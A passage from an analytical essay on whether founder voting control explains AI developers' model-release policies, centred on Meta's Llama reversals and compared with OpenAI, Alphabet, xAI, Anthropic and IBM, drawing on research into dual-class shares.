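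The episode also shows how investors could influence Meta's AI policy without winning a vote. The committee wrote that fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had made capital harder to find. If investors believe that publishing weights reduces their returns, they can demand a lower price for Class C shares or decline to buy them. Even with voting control, Zuckerberg would then have to weigh openness against the need to fund Meta's data centres.

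### What Zuckerberg says about his control

When employees asked about his power in July 2019, Zuckerberg told them that without voting control "there were several points where I would've been fired" (Newton, 2019, *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings*).

Zuckerberg's main example was from 2006, when Yahoo offered about a billion dollars for Facebook. Facebook had 10 million users and Myspace had 100 million. He refused to sell, which upset the board, and he recalled that nearly all the senior managers left. He also said control had let Facebook focus on building good mobile apps before filling them with ads, even when the share price had halved.

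Facebook did not create its ten-vote shares until 2009, so they cannot have protected Zuckerberg when he refused Yahoo's offer in 2006. He had control then because an earlier agreement with investors let him fill enough seats on a small board. The specific legal arrangement did not matter as long as nobody could remove him. His account also comes from a founder whose gamble succeeded, and founders who refused a good offer and then failed are rarely heard on the value of independence.

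He made the same point to the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025, while praising Dana White, who had just joined Meta's board. He said that because he controlled the company, he had "the benefit of not having to convince the board not to fire me". According to Speak AI's transcript of the interview, *#2255*, he said most chief executives try to persuade their boards to keep them on and pay them more, whereas he could use his board to gather clever people to help him solve problems. He wanted White's advice on resisting pressure from governments.

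These remarks are good evidence of how Zuckerberg regards his directors. A board that exists to give advice is unlikely to veto a model release, and he can choose advisers who share his outlook. The remarks are weaker evidence that he needed voting control for his AI policy, because he mentioned investors who wanted to sell the company or raise its short-term profits, but no one who wanted to fire him over Llama. In August 2026 he wrote that the heads of all the leading laboratories had extensive authority over releases, which suggests that he did not consider his votes essential to that authority.

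### Research on founder-controlled companies

The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the best-known argument for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may have an idea that will make the company unusually valuable but be unable to prove its value to investors, who may lack the necessary information or disagree about what the facts show. Investors who can dismiss the founder may do so before the idea has had time to work. If they give the founder secure control, they accept the risk of bad decisions in return for a share of the profits from good ones they would have blocked.

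The open release of Llama partly fits this description. Zuckerberg thought Meta would benefit if the industry built on its model, but many investors did not follow his reasoning. The metaverse fits better, because investors understood the plan, disliked it and wanted to end it. Spending on AI in 2026 hardly fits, because most large technology companies had the same idea.

The argument applies only to ideas meant to make all shareholders richer. Zuckerberg also gave public reasons for openness, such as preventing a few companies from controlling AI. Those may be excellent reasons, but if he had followed them at the expense of profit, other shareholders would have borne most of the loss.

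A controlling founder bears only his ownership share of any loss his decisions cause the company. A losing decision can still be worthwhile for him if he values a personal benefit, such as admiration or the satisfaction of weakening a rival, at more than his share of the loss. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta, so a decision that cost it $1 billion would cost him $135 million and the other shareholders $865 million. A founder who owned half the company would have to value the benefit at more than $500 million to make the same choice. However, Zuckerberg has most of his fortune in Meta, so a loss that is serious for the company is also serious for him.

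In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accepted that founder control can be useful when a company first sells shares, but argued that it becomes more costly with time. A founder who understood the original business may be the wrong person to run it after the technology changes. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping their votes, so they bear less and less of the cost of their mistakes. Even when the dual-class structure has become harmful, they have little reason to give it up, because they would lose all the private benefits of control and receive only a small part of the gain in the company's value. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that such structures expire after a fixed period unless outside shareholders vote to renew them.

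Meta has most of the features that worry critics of founder control. Zuckerberg's stake is small, his control has no end date, and the company has moved from social networks into AI, a different technology. It is harder to say whether he is the wrong person to lead that move. Llama 4 disappointed users under his leadership, but a year later Muse Spark brought Meta close to the leaders again.

Studies of company values give these arguments some support. *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, covers almost all dual-class companies in the United States from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and a 40% financial stake. The ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets was higher when insiders had a larger financial stake and lower when they had more of the votes.

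Founders with weaker businesses may be more likely to demand extra votes. To account for this possibility, the researchers used facts that help predict a dual-class structure but should not directly affect later performance, such as whether a company had been named after a person. The estimates stayed similar but became less certain. At Meta, the gap between votes and financial stake is about 47 percentage points, more than twice the average in their sample, so any harm from such a gap should be greater there.

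*The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares American dual-class companies that had listed since 1980 with similar companies whose shares had equal votes. Investors valued the young dual-class companies more highly, but this advantage disappeared about six to nine years after listing. Meta passed the ninth anniversary of its listing in 2021, before it had released any version of Llama. The average result is weak evidence about any one company, and Meta's shares have reached new highs since then.

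Neither study measured how companies decide what to give away, so they bear more on the quality of Zuckerberg's decisions in general than on Llama. A third study, *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, comes closer to what Meta's investors have complained about. It found that companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake tended to make worse acquisitions and pay their chief executives more, and that their capital spending added less to shareholders' wealth. The finding about pay applies poorly to Zuckerberg, who takes a salary of one dollar, but his votes have protected his decisions on capital spending.

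## Have AI developers with other ownership changed their release policies too?

OpenAI and IBM have both changed whether they publish their best language models, and neither has a founder who controls the votes. Elon Musk has even firmer control of xAI than Zuckerberg has of Meta, yet xAI's policy has changed much less. These cases help test the claim that Meta's reversals depended on Zuckerberg's votes, although each company differs from Meta in other ways that could explain its choices.

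### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Musk, wrote in its certificate of incorporation that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In 2019 it published GPT-2 but held back the full version for nine months because of possible misuse.

In June 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, instead of publishing the model. It said that the income would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who abused a paid service. Zuckerberg gave similar reasons about size and safety in July 2025, when he was preparing investors for a closed model.

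By then OpenAI also had commercial reasons to close its models. It had set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. But some of the founders had long expected to close the models. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". Musk replied, "Yup." He still sued in 2024, partly over OpenAI becoming less open, and a jury ruled against him in May 2026.

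OpenAI's Sam Altman said in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. On 5 August, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* noted that they were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Six days before the release, Zuckerberg had written that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, so the two companies were moving in opposite directions.

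OpenAI released the new models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one nearly matched OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, pointed out that the company was still keeping its most valuable work to itself. Two days later, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. The 2025 change was therefore only a partial reversal, like Meta's in October 2026, whereas the 2020 change was a full one. OpenAI has continued to offer its leading models, including the GPT-6 series, only through its own products and paid interface.

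Altman does not have voting control of OpenAI. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Bracy (2026), who campaigned against the restructuring, explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26% stake. Not For Private Gain, another group of critics, found that the Foundation can also stop a model's release on safety grounds.

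Most of the Foundation's directors, who would use that power, also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, counted only two of the eleven who did not. The Foundation's control still makes OpenAI legally different from Meta, because Altman cannot use his own votes to replace directors who oppose him.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid with it, and its stated complaint did not mention model weights. In that case, popularity with staff and investors protected Altman about as well as voting control would have.

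### Alphabet

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the ownership closest to Meta's. Fortune (2026) lists both as technology companies with dual-class shares. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its ten-vote shares and together had just over half the votes in 2025, but neither has a majority alone. Both left management in 2019. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, needs the founders' support to keep his job, but outside shareholders cannot remove him unless the founders agree.

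Google used to publish its best language models. BERT, from 2018, became a standard tool for researchers, and in 2019 Google published all sizes of T5, the largest with 11 billion weights. It then withheld LaMDA in 2021 and PaLM in 2022. PaLM had 540 billion weights, and Meta later compared Llama 1 with it. Since the first Gemini model came out in December 2023, Google has sold access to the Gemini series, its main models, without publishing their weights.

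The known accounts of Google's change in publication policy focus on managers and competition more than on the founders' votes. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February to share their findings only after Google had turned them into products. OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly on Google's published research. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer argued that the company could not keep a lead over open models and should work with outside developers, as Meta was doing by accident.

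Google followed a small part of that advice. In February 2024 it published Gemma, a family of models based on the same research as Gemini. The first two had 2 billion and 7 billion weights, far fewer than Google's leading models. In late 2026 Meta adopted a similar division, selling its strongest models and offering weaker ones for download.

Alphabet had changed its release policy under founder control by 2022. From 2023 to 2026, it kept its best models closed, while Meta opened its best models and then closed one. Alphabet's founders had enough votes to support a change at any time, so votes alone don't explain why Meta changed.

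### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it has changed owners more often than the other companies here. It merged with his social network, X, in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and now runs the AI work under the name SpaceXAI.

Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, are also enough on their own to elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from overseers of investment funds objecting to another rule, which lets only Class B votes remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director. Because he controls those votes, he can't be removed without his consent. Meta's directors, by contrast, could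 dismiss Zuckerberg if they acted before he replaced them.

Musk has published some of xAI's models. In March 2024, seventeen days after suing OpenAI, he released the weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It was a base model, without the extra training that made the paid version useful for conversation. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, under a licence that barred people from using it to train other models.

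xAI has not given its newest models the same treatment. If Lambert was right that Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model in October 2026, nobody could download a stronger Grok. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) had covered the launch of a new flagship two months earlier. SpaceXAI also made its programming tool, Grok Build, open source in July 2026, according to Eastmoney's *马斯克旗下SpaceXAI宣布开源Grok Build* (2026), but that is separate from the weights of the model the tool uses.

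This record suggests that xAI has had roughly one policy: sell the current model and sometimes publish an old one. On a stricter reading, xAI became more open when it published Grok-1, because it announced a better model only eleven days later, and has become more closed since. Musk's control was secure throughout, so he could have made xAI more open or more closed.

xAI's legal form seems to have made little difference. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. It published one model before the change and one after.

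### Anthropic

Anthropic has never published the weights of Claude, its family of language models. Seven former OpenAI employees who worried that AI could become very dangerous founded the company in 2021. It has sold access to Claude since March 2023.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes how two groups share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

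On paper, the trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, without the founders' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust has final authority, because the founders and employees acting together can overrule it. The founders' power is also limited. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's. That share disappears once the company holding it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Meta's charter has no similar provision for Zuckerberg's departure.

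Outside investors accepted these terms. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, for about $81 billion, after warning buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Investors who object to weak voting rights in principle can evidently still buy the shares if they like the business. That may be encouraging for Meta, which plans to sell shares with no votes.

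Anthropic's ownership structure cannot have caused its closed release policy, because the policy is older. Anthropic created the trust's special shares in May 2023, two months after it first sold access to Claude, and the trust's power to choose directors grew in stages. The founders' extra votes are newer still. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before.

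Because Anthropic kept the weights private, it could also withdraw models after release. It disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after an American export order of 12 June 2026, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. So governments can influence releases by companies with quite different owners.

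### IBM

IBM has neither a controlling founder nor a special body to protect a mission. Each share has one vote, and no investor has close to a majority. The chief executive, Arvind Krishna, joined as a researcher in 1990, and shareholders can replace the directors who keep him in his job.

IBM nevertheless opened its models. It offered the first Granite language models in September 2023 to customers of watsonx, its paid AI platform, without publishing their weights. In May 2024 it published a set of Granite models for programming, with up to 34 billion weights, and that October it released Granite 3.0, its new general-purpose models. It released both sets under Apache 2.0, a less restrictive licence than the one Meta was using for Llama.

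Releasing open models suited IBM's business because it earns much of its money from software and consulting for large organisations, many of which want to run a model on their own computers and adapt it to private data. IBM had also paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which sells support for free software, so its managers and investors already knew how to make money from software that customers could download for free.

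Krishna did not need voting control to do this. But the main Granite 3.0 model had only 8 billion weights and was much weaker than the best models of its day, so IBM gave up little potential revenue by releasing it. He might have met more resistance if he had proposed giving away a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The comparison

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Is a mission part of its legal form? | Has it changed its policy on its best model? | Direction |
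| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | No | Yes | Researchers only to open in 2023, then closed in 2026 |
| OpenAI | The board, which the Foundation appoints | Yes | Yes | Open to closed in 2020; weaker models open since 2025 |
| Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | No | Yes, but not since 2022 | Open to closed; smaller models open since 2024 |
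| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, through his own votes | No, though it was until 2024 | Not clearly | Newest models closed, some older ones open |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Yes | No | Closed throughout |
| IBM | The board, which ordinary shareholders elect | No | Yes | Closed to open in 2024 |

OpenAI and IBM reversed their policies without founder control, so such control is not necessary for reversals in general. Alphabet since 2022, and xAI on the looser reading, show that it is not sufficient either, because a founder with enough votes may leave the policy alone. This second finding adds little, since few people would argue that votes force a founder to change course. The more plausible claim about Meta is that Zuckerberg wanted to change the policy and his votes kept investors from interfering.

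OpenAI is a poor test of that claim because its investors could not dismiss Altman, even though he had no controlling votes. A nonprofit board held that power, and such a board can protect managers from investors much as a founder's shares do. Only IBM's chief executive had no such protection from ordinary shareholders, and his company published small models. The table has no example of an investor-controlled company giving away one of the world's best models, as Meta nearly did with Llama 3.1.

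Protection from investors is more useful to a company opening a valuable model than to one closing its models to sell access, as OpenAI did in 2020 and Meta did in 2026. The table is therefore more informative about Meta's closing than about its earlier openness.

Including different companies could change the result of this comparison. DeepSeek, which its founder Liang Wenfeng controlled when it released R1, published its best models under permissive terms, so including it would make founder control seem to favour openness. Alibaba, where a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the directors, has published many Qwen models but kept some of its largest ones closed. With so few companies, reclassifying xAI alone would change whether founder-controlled developers seem more or less likely to reverse their release policies.

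Their market positions also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to models, while Meta had a large advertising business when it published Llama. IBM was too far behind the leaders to charge much for its models alone. A company's release policy may well depend more on its business than on who owns it.

The people who set release policy often designed the ownership too, so the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's lawyers traced the company's trust to the founders' belief that AI might soon be immensely powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The same belief gave the founders a reason to keep Claude's weights private. In 2026 the company asked shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Musk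 chose xAI's legal form and later dropped it, and he also decided which models to publish.

Comparing one company before and after a change of control avoids some of these problems, because much else about the company stays the same. Anthropic's models remained closed after its founders gained their votes, but only weeks have passed since then. xAI kept publishing old models after it gave up its public benefit status. OpenAI did close its best model a year after creating a for-profit arm, but it had started holding back GPT-2 shortly before it announced that arm. These cases don't establish what Zuckerberg would have done with one vote per share, because he has been Meta's controlling shareholder for as long as it has been building language models.
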